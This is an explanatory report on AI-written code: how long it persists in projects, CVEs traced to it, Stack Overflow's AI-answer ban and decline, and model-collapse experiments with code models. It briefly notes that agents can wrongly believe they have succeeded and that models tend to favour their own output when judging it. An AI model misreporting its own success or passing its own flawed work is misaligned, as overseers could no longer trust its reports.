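Mao and colleagues found little difference in the first week after a commit. Over 90 days, AI-written code had somewhat more follow-up fixes and took longer to settle, mainly because people repeatedly revised a small number of commits. They identified fixes by words such as "fix" and "revert" in commit messages, so their result may have the same weakness.

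In all these studies, projects did not discard agents' code soon after merging it. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the agents' lines were unchanged after at least five months. A crawler collecting training data months after a merge will usually copy the code as the agent wrote it, including any faults nobody has noticed.

### Vulnerabilities in released software

Some assistants' mistakes have become publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 CVEs from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026 that the lab traced to AI-written code. It rates 43 of them high or critical. One vulnerability, in MyTube, a program Claude Code had contributed to, let people gain administrator rights without logging in.

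The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Over the same months, use of Claude Code's marker rose even faster in the critical packages described earlier. There was more AI-written code that could contain flaws, and more of it was recognisable, so the higher count doesn't show that AI-written code became less secure.

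The 78 cases also can't be turned into a rate, because the rest of the 46,831 security advisories the lab scanned weren't necessarily about human mistakes. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, gives the example of OpenClaw in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The project had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but most traces of AI use were gone, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimated that the true total was five to ten times what the lab could detect, or very roughly 400 to 800. He extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, which may be unusual. The lab's count may also include false positives, since it used a language model, GPT-5.4, to verify recent entries.

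The total number of reported vulnerabilities is an even poorer guide. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub had reviewed 10,492 advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, about three times as many as in each of the three previous full years. An increase like this can come from people looking harder for old flaws as well as from new flaws.

Some vulnerability reports are also fictional. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. Those 54 still reached the US government's official database, and one received the highest possible severity score.

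### Assistants that repair vulnerabilities

AI agents now take part in hundreds of security fixes. Segal and colleagues examined the commits cited in all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. In 448 advisories, at least one cited commit directly credited an AI agent, most often Claude. Another 21 had weaker evidence of AI use. Of these 469 advisories, 200 concerned high-severity flaws and 49 concerned critical ones. The team discarded 29 other advisories because a person's name had matched the name of an AI tool.

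Most of these advisories date from 2026, but they make up at most about 4% of that year's total. The real share of AI-assisted repairs could be higher, because markers miss a lot of AI use, or lower, because a commit cited in an advisory isn't always the repair itself.

The 448 repairs and the 78 flaws were counted too differently to show that agents fix far more flaws than they cause. Segal and colleagues counted a repair if an agent's name appeared in a cited commit, while Georgia Tech's researchers counted a flaw only if they could show that AI-written code had contributed to it. The two counts also cover different periods, and some of the repairs may have fixed mistakes that agents had made earlier.

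A security repair can also add a new weakness. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the code scanner Semgrep raised new warnings on 104 of 675 AI-generated security pull requests (15.4%). The most common problem was a text-matching pattern that certain inputs could make slow enough to stop a service from responding. The warnings were not confirmed as vulnerabilities, and maintainers had not accepted all the pull requests.

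Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) saw the same side effect in the laboratory, where some fixes for insecure code created new weaknesses. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, they had five models complete ten pieces of code that invited common weaknesses, then tried four ways of making the results safer. Further training on secure examples worked best, and every method eliminated SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The new weaknesses were often in code that the model had added to check a user's input.

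*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* traced bug fixes written by humans back to the commits that last changed the repaired lines, which is a standard way to find where a bug came from. The fixes led back to AI commits less often than chance would predict. The researchers think this is because developers mostly use agents for bug fixes and maintenance. The result is evidence against agents leaving an unusual number of bugs for people to fix, but it covers only bugs that somebody has found and fixed.

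Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code, so newer models should leave fewer flaws to repair. But flaws that tests don't reveal are the most likely to stay in a project, and on SusVibes, a set of tasks based on real repositories, the best agents still wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten.

Like the invented name react-codeshift, a flaw that stays in a file can mislead agents that read it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that an agent may follow an insecure pattern in a project's existing code and so repeat old vulnerabilities in new code.

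## What has AI done to programming question-and-answer sites?

Programmers have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programming. They asked 969 in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). The site has banned AI-written answers since December 2022. Some got through, but they were probably a small share of all answers. Later training data will probably suffer less from those than from the loss of answers and corrections that people no longer write.

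### Why these sites matter for training

A Stack Overflow page shows code, as a GitHub file does, along with the problem the code was meant to solve and what other programmers thought of it. Readers can vote answers up or down, edit them, or comment on them. Cornelißen mentions comments warning that a solution no longer works from a certain version on. For example, someone can point out under an old answer that uses `df.append` that the call no longer works. A GitHub file with the same line will rarely include such a warning.

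Jody Bailey, Stack Overflow's chief product and technology officer, told The New Stack, a technology news site, that most large language models use the site's data and that most of their developers have signed agreements to do so. Bailey added that the models tend to favour the answer with the most votes, while engineers often want one three or four places down. Votes can mislead because an old answer has had years to collect them.

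### The ban on AI-written answers

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. They consulted the company first. They called the rule temporary because the few moderators present that weekend did not think they had the right to make a permanent one. It later became permanent, with strong support in users' votes. The 29 July version of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) bans all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer that a person wrote.

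The moderators' main problem was checking ChatGPT's answers, which were often wrong but looked plausible. People who could not or would not check the answers themselves were posting thousands of them. Finding a mistake often required an expert to read the answer carefully, and the volunteers could not keep up.

The policy gives no error rate, and its description of wrong answers is based on ChatGPT as it was in late 2022. Churilov's 2–3% rate of invented packages in answers to real Stack Overflow questions is much newer, but it excludes all other mistakes, such as wrong explanations.

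Some reasons for the ban would apply even to a model that was nearly always right. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, people who ask there expect an answer that a human wrote and checked, and could have asked an AI tool themselves if they had wanted its answer. Another reason it gives is that these tools do not cite their sources properly. Moderators will usually delete an AI-written post, along with any reputation points its author earned from it, and may suspend repeat offenders.

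Other sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, can set their own rules. Those that allow AI-written posts require the author to credit the tool. Anyone who posts an AI-written answer on Stack Overflow has good reason to hide its source, so people who build training data from the site can't expect such answers to be labeled.

### The strike of 2023

In late May 2023 Stack Overflow Inc. privately told moderators across its network to stop acting against posts just because they seemed AI-written, and it announced the change later. A user of Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, wrote in *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* that moderators could no longer rely on typical AI phrasing or a detection tool's result. They could still remove an AI-written post for being bad, but the user expected this to happen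 rarely because Server Fault had little moderation.

Moderators and other contributors went on strike in early June, demanding the right to enforce the rules against AI answers again. They also had older grievances. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a community that had expected a say in decisions since the network's founding in 2009 and had lost trust in the company after a dispute in 2019.

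### The estimate of 70 to 100 answers a week

Philippe defended the company's decision in *GPT on the platform*, a June 2023 staff post, estimating that Stack Overflow was receiving only 70–100 AI-written answers a week.

The estimate came from saved drafts. The site saves a draft a few seconds after a writer stops typing, so someone who composes an answer there usually leaves several, while someone who pastes in a finished answer from ChatGPT leaves few. But many people write their own answers elsewhere and paste them in, so the company could not tell from a small number of drafts whether a particular answer came from a model. It instead tracked the ratio between answers with many drafts and answers with few, and used it to estimate the weekly total.

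By this measure, there were about 700 AI answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers. The number then fell steeply.

Philippe compared the estimate with the number of suspensions. Among people who posted three or more answers in a given week, moderators used to suspend about 0.4% within the next three weeks. Once moderators could suspend people for using ChatGPT, this rose to 6.6%. If each of the suspended people, about 110 a week, had posted exactly three AI answers, the total would have been at least 330 a week. The drafts suggested fewer than 100, so Philippe concluded that moderators were probably suspending many people who had not used AI.

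The company also tested a detection program from Hugging Face on 500 answers from before ChatGPT's release. The program wrongly flagged about 18% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and about 8% at 0.9. The company wanted a rate below 2%.

Users disputed both the statistics and the method. Commenters in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023) discussed whether using a ChatGPT browser extension would affect the number of saved drafts, but didn't settle the question. A simpler problem is that a person who pastes in an AI answer and edits it for a few minutes will leave several drafts, just like someone who wrote the whole answer. Philippe accepted that people might have found ways of using ChatGPT that the measure missed, but saw little evidence of it.

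Other users thought 500 answers was too small a sample. One suggestion in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* was to run the detector on every answer from the past year, including deleted ones, and see whether the average score rose. Some also said they could recognise unedited ChatGPT text themselves. According to a comment in *Timeline for GPT on the platform*, one user relied heavily on a poster's earlier answers to confirm a suspicion. A program that scores a single text doesn't have those earlier answers to compare, so its error rate does not measure how often moderators were wrong.

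Another weakness of the comparison with suspensions is that it assumes people posted their AI answers at about the time moderators suspended them. Moderators working through a backlog in May could have been suspending people for answers from February, when there were far more AI answers by the company's own count.

Neither side could prove its case. The company could not show that particular suspensions were mistaken, because it had no reliable way to tell who had used AI. But it also could not confirm many of the suspensions that people appealed, which was very unusual for moderators' decisions.

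At the estimated peak rate of 700 a week, people would have posted about 36,000 AI answers in a year. Stack Overflow has more than 24 million questions, according to 机器之心's *Stack Overflow快死了！新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese report on the site's decline. Even if the drafts missed four out of five AI answers, the year's total would equal less than 1% of the number of questions. The AI share of recent answers could be much higher, and measurements from 2023 can't rule that out.

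### What the ban did to participation

*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow after the ban with AskProgramming, a programming forum on Reddit. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers after the ban, and there were signs that fewer newcomers contributed.

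The result for quality is more convincing than the one for quantity. Stack Overflow's ban began five days after ChatGPT's release, so a later fall in posting could be due to either the ban or the release. The comparison with Reddit helps, because programmers there could use ChatGPT too, but ChatGPT may have replaced more of what people used Stack Overflow for. The researchers also checked their findings against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which was imposed for reasons unrelated to Stack Overflow.

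Philippe blamed enforcement for driving away the people who answered most. The number who posted at least three answers a week fell by 42% between ChatGPT's release and June 2023. These people had usually written about half of all answers. The company calculated that suspensions would remove about 2.2% of them each week, close to the actual weekly fall of 2.4%.

Two similar numbers do not show that one caused the other. Philippe also argued that answerers had not run out of questions, since there were about 18 new questions a week per frequent answerer, and that ratio was rising. But the ratio would also rise if answerers left faster than questions declined, and it does not show whether answerers wanted to answer the questions that remained.

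Stack Exchange tested a banner reminding people on Stack Overflow that AI-written answers were not allowed, and reported the result in January 2024. Users flagged fewer posts as AI-written, which may mean that fewer people posted AI answers or that those who did disguised them more carefully. The banner had no significant effect on how often people answered, so it seems to have done little harm.

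### The collapse in questions

| Month | New questions | Compared with November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | 190% |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | 100% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 16% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 3.8% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 1.6% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.9% |

Cornelißen took these counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database, and they leave out deleted questions. People have had more time to delete questions from older months, so the real fall is probably steeper. Recent counts also shrink as deletions continue. For July 2026, 机器之心 reported 1,304 questions in mid-August, but the query Cornelißen used showed 1,175 in late October.

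The number of new questions had already fallen by almost half from its peak, over more than eight years, when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Many programmers blame that earlier decline on the site's habit of closing questions quickly and its harsh tone towards beginners. Over the next two years, the number fell by more than four-fifths from its November 2022 level.

Researchers estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They chose Russian and Chinese programming sites, because users there had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics than at programming. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

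The estimated fall is relative to posting on the comparison sites. If posting on Stack Overflow fell to 60% of its earlier level while posting on the comparison sites fell to 80%, the relative fall would be 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 25%. Any fall the sites had in common, perhaps from a seasonal lull, cancels out. Some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also covers only the first six months, before most of the collapse.

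AI may mainly have replaced easy questions that the site had already answered, which would be some comfort. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, and 16% said they visited more to check AI answers. Stack Overflow's head of community, replying to reports of the company's demise, wrote that developers also report asking more advanced questions (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

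Some of the missing questions were surely duplicates. But September averaged only about 32 new questions a day across all programming languages and libraries, too few to cover much of what changes in them. The survey also probably overstates people's attachment to the site, since Stack Overflow ran it.

The site may also be losing its experts. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). But the comparison with Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, which also leaves fewer people who can spot a bad answer.

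### The company's own AI tools

Stack Overflow has added AI to the site in ways the ban does not cover. In February 2025, it announced an experiment on some Stack Exchange sites in which a model drafted answers that only moderators and users with enough reputation could see and check (Stack Overflow, 2025).

Stack Overflow has included a chatbot called AI Assist since 2 December 2025. According to Stack Overflow (2025), it searches the network for relevant human answers and shows the best ones with credit to their authors. A language model then checks these answers for gaps and adds its own knowledge if necessary. If the search finds nothing useful, the model answers alone, according to Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025).

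Stack Overflow's (2025) announcement on the network's discussion site had a score of −272 within days. One user asked the chatbot how to add a function to a single object in Python. The chatbot gave code identical to that in an accepted answer from 14 years earlier, but cited no source. A staff member replied that the search had found nothing relevant.

AI Assist doesn't post its replies as answers on the site, so its mistakes don't directly enter the questions and answers that corpus builders use. But if a reply satisfies someone who would otherwise have posted a question, nobody else gets the chance to correct or improve that reply.

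Stack Overflow for Agents, which opened as a test version in June 2026, publishes AI-written posts. Agents use it to look up solutions and share new ones, including accounts of how they fixed a bug. Stack Overflow (2026) says an agent should show each draft to its human user before publishing it. Other agents and developers who try the solution then report whether it worked. The company presents the results to AI developers as useful data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

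This could replace some of the corrections that people used to write. But Velosa (2026), in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, points out that an agent can wrongly believe it has succeeded, whereas AI companies can check their own agents' work with tests. Human reviewers may not catch many mistakes either, since even people who check an agent's code carefully often approve some of its actions without looking closely. A mistake that both the agent and the reviewers miss could end up in a later model's training data.

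### Wrong answers and missing corrections

The evidence for missing corrections is much stronger than the evidence for a large number of wrong AI answers. The fall in questions is far too big to be a measurement error, while the main estimate of AI answers depends on counting drafts and was disputed from the start. Even if every question in September 2026 had received a wrong AI answer and nobody had removed any of them, that would have added only 969 wrong answers. That month had about 108,000 fewer questions than November 2022. ChatGPT did not cause all of that difference, and many of the missing questions would have added little, but they would also have brought answers, comments and edits.

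A few wrong answers could still do harm where a model has little else to learn from. If a new library has only three questions on the site, one wrong answer is a large part of what a model can learn about the library there. With fewer readers, it is also less likely that anyone will vote the answer down.

It is less certain how much the missing corrections will harm later models. Developers can still train models on documentation, code and public discussions on GitHub. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether documentation and code alone can make up for the loss. Unlike a good comment, they often don't state plainly that some piece of code used to work and no longer does. Programmers still discover such things, but they now tend to do so in private conversations with an assistant, where nobody else can find the answer.

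## Does training on AI-written code make the next model worse?

Code models get worse when researchers repeatedly retrain them on only their own output. A single round of this has improved some models, though, and developers also train models successfully on generated code that has passed tests. Real training corpora mix AI-written code with a lot of human code, and nobody appears to have trained several generations of code models on a realistic mixture.

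### How models forget

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, asked what will happen to language models once earlier models have written much of the text online. They found that each generation loses a little more of the information in the original data, which they called **model collapse**. Models lose rare content first. Later, their output has little in common with the original data and often very little variety.

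The main cause is sampling. Suppose one program in 10,000 uses a certain library, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the model writes 10,000 programs, the chance that none of them uses the library is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those programs will have no examples of the library, and neither will any model after it. Further errors arise because a model may be too simple to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

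Model collapse can therefore erase rare mistakes as easily as rare good code, and common habits are the most likely to remain. This favors outdated code, because a library's newest calls are rarer than the deprecated ones they replace.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. Each generation of the model generated a continuation of every passage in the training text, and the next generation was trained on these continuations. The team measured **perplexity**, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when predicting the next fragment of text, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34, and later generations scored 20–28 points higher.

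When the team put a random 10% of the original articles back into each generation's data, performance fell only slightly. The team also trained those models for ten passes over their data instead of five, so the retained articles may not account for all of the difference.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

The old web stays online when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. In each round, the newest model wrote as many stories as the original collection held.

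When the new stories replaced the old ones, each model predicted unseen stories worse than the one before. Adding the new stories to the old ones instead kept the error level or reduced it. The larger amount of data did not explain this, because models trained on an equally large collection of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. If new data replace old data, each round adds about the same squared error E, so the total after n rounds is nE. If data accumulate, the newest data make up only 1/i of the total in round i, and the error they add shrinks to E/i². The total is then

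E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

which never exceeds about 1.65E. With a growing dataset that is entirely synthetic, the terms shrink only as 1/i, and the sum grows slowly but without limit.

Generated data can still do harm even if the error has a limit. In the same study, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse even when data accumulated, and the faces lost details such as glasses. The "real" stories are also a weak stand-in for human writing, because they came from TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

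Later theory has narrowed the claim. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation can prevent collapse for well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulating large amounts of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but that including even 1% real data changes this result.

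*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse. For code, the age of that data matters because human-written files from 2018 can keep a model's general programming ability from drifting, but they can't teach it a function that a library introduced in 2026.

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely, since AI companies keep their old data, but they take the loss of rare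 content seriously. Two of them also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, so they are not neutral.

The stricter definition is more useful for coding mistakes. If new models wrote twice as many insecure lines as 2024 models, and the rate then levelled off, users would be worse off even though the error had a limit.

Old public code mostly stays online as new code is added. A crawler that copies the current files of every repository will pick up human-written code from years ago unless somebody has edited or deleted it. Both of the main experiments on code discard all the old data, which makes them a worst case.

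### Ten generations of one code model

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated the Wikipedia experiment with code. They had reviewed 72 security papers and found ten that trained models on generated data. None of the ten papers discussed the risk of collapse. In their own test, they first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, a very small code model, on 50,000 samples of Python. The trained model then generated a dataset of the same size for training the next model. They continued for ten generations, training each later model only on its predecessor's code.

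Evertz and colleagues used the first trained model to measure the perplexity of the code from every generation. Both the average and the spread went up, so later code was harder for that model to predict and varied more in how predictable it was. They conclude that errors had accumulated, and they warn of subtle bugs and vulnerabilities.

The experiment shows that a code model's output drifts when each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, but not that the drift produces more bugs. Code can be hard to predict because it is broken or just because it is different, and the team did not run the programs or check them for weaknesses. The starting data may not have been written by humans either. Judging by the dataset's name, which includes "self-oss-instruct" and "exec-filter", a model had written the samples and somebody had kept only those that ran.

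### What a gate does to the training data

Song and colleagues measured correctness directly, and they also tested whether a gate between rounds prevents the decline. The gate formula from the start of this account follows from ordinary probability. For a task x, the chance that the model writes program c and the gate accepts it is p(c|x) · r(x,c). Adding this up over every program the model could write gives Z(x), the share of its output that the gate accepts. Among the accepted programs, c therefore has the share

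q(c|x) = p(c|x) · r(x,c) / Z(x).

If the next model learned q perfectly and the same gate operated in every round, even a mediocre gate would greatly reduce the share of faulty programs. A reviewer who rejects half of the faulty programs and no sound ones halves the odds of a fault each round. If one program in ten is faulty at the start, five rounds cut the odds from 1:9 to 1:288, leaving about 0.3% of programs faulty.

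Now suppose the reviewer gives every program the model is likely to write the same chance of acceptance, κ. Since the probabilities p(c|x) add up to one, Z(x) equals κ. Then

q(c|x) = p(c|x) · κ / κ = p(c|x),

and the accepted code has exactly the same mix of good and bad as the code before review. It makes no difference whether κ is 95% or 25%. A reviewer can reject three programs out of four and still filter nothing.

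Song and colleagues fear that a model reviewing its own code will end up in this position, because language models tend to favour text in their own style. The mathematics doesn't show that this must happen, only what follows if it does. The same paper also contains a more hopeful result. If an AI reviewer's chance of accepting a program never differs from a trusted outside reviewer's by more than ε, and the outside reviewer accepts at least a share z of the model's code for each task, then the two accepted distributions differ by at most

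2ε / (z − ε),

where the difference is the sum of the gaps in probability over all programs. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, this is 0.22, which means that at most 11% of the accepted code would change. An AI reviewer can therefore be a good gate as long as it stays accurate.

Without a gate, r is always 1 and q equals p, so the formula also implies that a perfect learner would not change. Any decline would then have to come from the sampling and the training.

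### Five rounds with four models

Song and colleagues used four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a gate picked 5,000 of those programs, and the team trained the model on them for 3,000 steps. They added no fresh human-written code in the main experiments.

They compared five policies. One had no gate. A compile check accepted programs that Python could translate into a runnable form, and a set of quality rules rejected very short or repetitive programs. Two policies relied on the model itself. With the perplexity gate, the team kept the quarter of the programs that the model found most predictable. With self-scoring, the model judged whether each program was "good" or "bad", and the team kept the quarter with the highest values of

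log P(good) − log P(bad).

The table gives the share of problems solved on two standard tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, before the experiment and after the fifth round.

| Model | Test | Start | No gate | Compile check | Quality rules | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| | MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
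| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| | MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| | MBPP+ | 49.2% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| Code Llama (7B) | HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| | MBPP+ | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

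Every model ended up scoring far below its starting point under every policy. Scores fell most on harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 23.8% at the start and at most 1% at the end, whichever policy was used.

### Do outside checks work better than self-review?

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs checks from outside the model, but their results give little support for this. Self-scoring produced the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, SantaCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder did best with an outside check, but StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no gate.

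The differences between policies are also small enough to be chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so Qwen2.5-Coder's final scores correspond to 7 solved problems with no gate, 16 with the compile check and 20 with self-scoring. The paper describes 200 attempts at each problem, but all its detailed scores equal whole numbers of solved problems, which suggests the model tried each problem only once. If so, a gap of four problems is very weak evidence of a real difference, but the fall from 61 problems to 20 or fewer is far too large to be chance.

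Another of their tests, in which they randomly reversed some of the compile gate's decisions, suggests the same. With 5% of decisions reversed, Qwen2.5-Coder kept only 4% of its original score on the ordinary HumanEval test. With 20% reversed, it kept 26%, slightly more than the 23% it kept with an accurate gate. More wrong decisions should not help, so individual runs probably vary a great deal.

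Song and colleagues describe the compile check and quality rules as "human-style" gates, but acknowledge that they are only automatic stand-ins. No person reviewed the code, and no test suite checked whether it worked. Python will compile `import vectorcache`, `df.append(new_row)` and a call with `shell=True` without error, so the compile check would accept all three mistakes from the start of this report.

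Even the figures for code that ran are too high. In a check of 500 programs after one round with the compile gate, 88.2% counted as passing, but that included the 76.2% that stopped because an import failed. Only 12.0% ran without an error. Some of the missing packages may have been real but not installed on the test machine. Because the measure counts failed imports as passes, it cannot detect an invented package.

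Cleaner training data also did not reliably produce a better model. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs accepted by the compile gate passed the execution check, compared with 32.0% of those accepted by self-scoring, but the self-scored model did slightly better on HumanEval+. After one round, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 12.2% of HumanEval+ with the compile gate and 26.2% with no gate, although according to the gate formula, removing programs that don't compile should not make the remaining data worse.

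Something besides faulty code probably damaged the models. Long training on a small, narrow set of programs could have done so, whether people or AI wrote them. The paper reports no comparison in which the same models trained on 5,000 human-written programs for the same number of steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of the training method.

Adding a small amount of new code did not stop the models from getting worse. Song and colleagues tested a version in which 5% of each round's training data was fresh, verified code from outside. After five rounds, the model kept 18.0% of its original score, compared with 24.7% with the gate but no fresh code, and 36.4% with neither. This seems to conflict with the Wikipedia experiment, where keeping 10% of the original data nearly prevented the decline. But results varied so much between runs that it is hard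 to say whether 5% was too little or the fresh code happened to coincide with a bad run.

### Models that improved on their own code

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) got the opposite result from a single round of training in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They collected about 10,000 competition problems and had each model write one solution per problem. After removing only empty answers and one-line stubs, they trained each model on its own remaining solutions, whether or not they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a recent version of LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

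Their explanation concerns how a model chooses each fragment of text. At some points in a program, such as after `if n ==`, only one value may be right, but the model still gives many wrong ones a small probability. At other points, such as the start of a function, several approaches would work. The team generated the training solutions with settings that exclude the least likely fragments. Training on these solutions taught the models to avoid unlikely errors while keeping a choice of approaches. Adjusting the settings of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, without any training, never raised its score above 43.5%.

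Excluding unlikely fragments is also a filter, although it doesn't check whether a program works. It can remove occasional mistakes but not habitual ones. If a model nearly always writes `df.append`, the training would preserve it because it is the likely text. The gain also came from one round of training on one kind of problem, so it doesn't rule out a decline over many rounds.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered code made it worse on both of their coding tests. They then had the model check whether each solution fitted the question, whether its facts and logic were sound, and whether it was correct. The model repeated each check up to five times, and a single negative verdict ruled out a solution. Training on the solutions that passed raised the coding score by 8.3 points.

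The two teams disagree about unfiltered code, possibly because Zhang and colleagues chose sampling settings for each model while Lee and Liang used the same settings throughout. The teams also used different problems and versions of Qwen3.

Lee and Liang's result is evidence that self-review can work, since the same model wrote and judged the code, without running it or using a stronger model. Their review was much stricter than a single choice between "good" and "bad", and their model was newer than Song and colleagues' models. The model's ability seems to matter, because the gains were smaller and less consistent for a version with 0.6 billion parameters. Like the Apple team, Lee and Liang did not repeat the process for several generations, so it is unknown whether the reviewer would stay reliable.

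### When errors would build up

A simple calculation shows what would decide the matter in a corpus of human and AI-written code. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Let h be the error rate in human code and a the share of the corpus that AI wrote. A model learns from a corpus with error rate e and writes code with error rate k·e, so k is above 1 if the model makes the error more often than its training data did. A share s of its errors survives review and filtering. The next corpus then has the error rate

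e′ = (1 − a)·h + a·k·s·e.

The human code contributes the first term and the AI-written code the second. If a·k·s is below 1, the error rate settles where e′ equals e, which is at

e = (1 − a)·h / (1 − a·k·s).

This is higher than h only if k·s is above 1, which means errors build up only if models add them faster than reviewers and filters remove them. The examples below use h = 2% and k = 1.5.

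| AI share of corpus (a) | Errors that survive (s) | k·s | Error rate settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.35 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 90% | 1.35 | 10.9% |
| 70% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.3% |

A larger share of AI-written code raises the error rate sharply when most errors survive into the training data, but lowers it when few do. If half of the corpus is AI-written and 90% of the errors survive, the error rate rises from 2% to 2.35% in one generation and to about 2.7% after three. With an AI share of 80% and the same survival rate, a·k·s would be 1.08 and the error rate would keep climbing until the formula no longer applied. If AI had written the whole corpus, there would be no human code to hold the rate down, as in the experiments that replace the old data.

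Nobody has measured k·s, but comparisons of AI-written and human code give a rough idea of it. Mao and colleagues found high-risk warnings at almost the same rate in both, which suggests a value close to 1. Singla and colleagues found that agents chose library versions with known vulnerabilities 1.5 times as often as people did, although that figure includes changes that maintainers may have rejected. The value probably differs between mistakes, so some could become more common while others disappear.

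The formula needs changes for two of the mistakes. Models invent package names that they have never seen, so they would produce phantom packages even from a perfect corpus. If b is the rate at which a model invents names without having learned them, then

e′ = (1 − a)·h + a·s·(k·e + b).

Suppose a corpus is half AI-written, with h = 0, k = 1 and b = 4%, and only 5% of the invented names survive because most cause an immediate failure. The rate then settles at 0.103%, compared with 0.1% if models learned no invented names from the corpus. Nearly every phantom package would therefore be newly invented, and cleaning the corpus would hardly help.

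When a library removes a function, every old file that calls it becomes a bad example, so the human error rate h for outdated calls rises even if nobody makes a new mistake.

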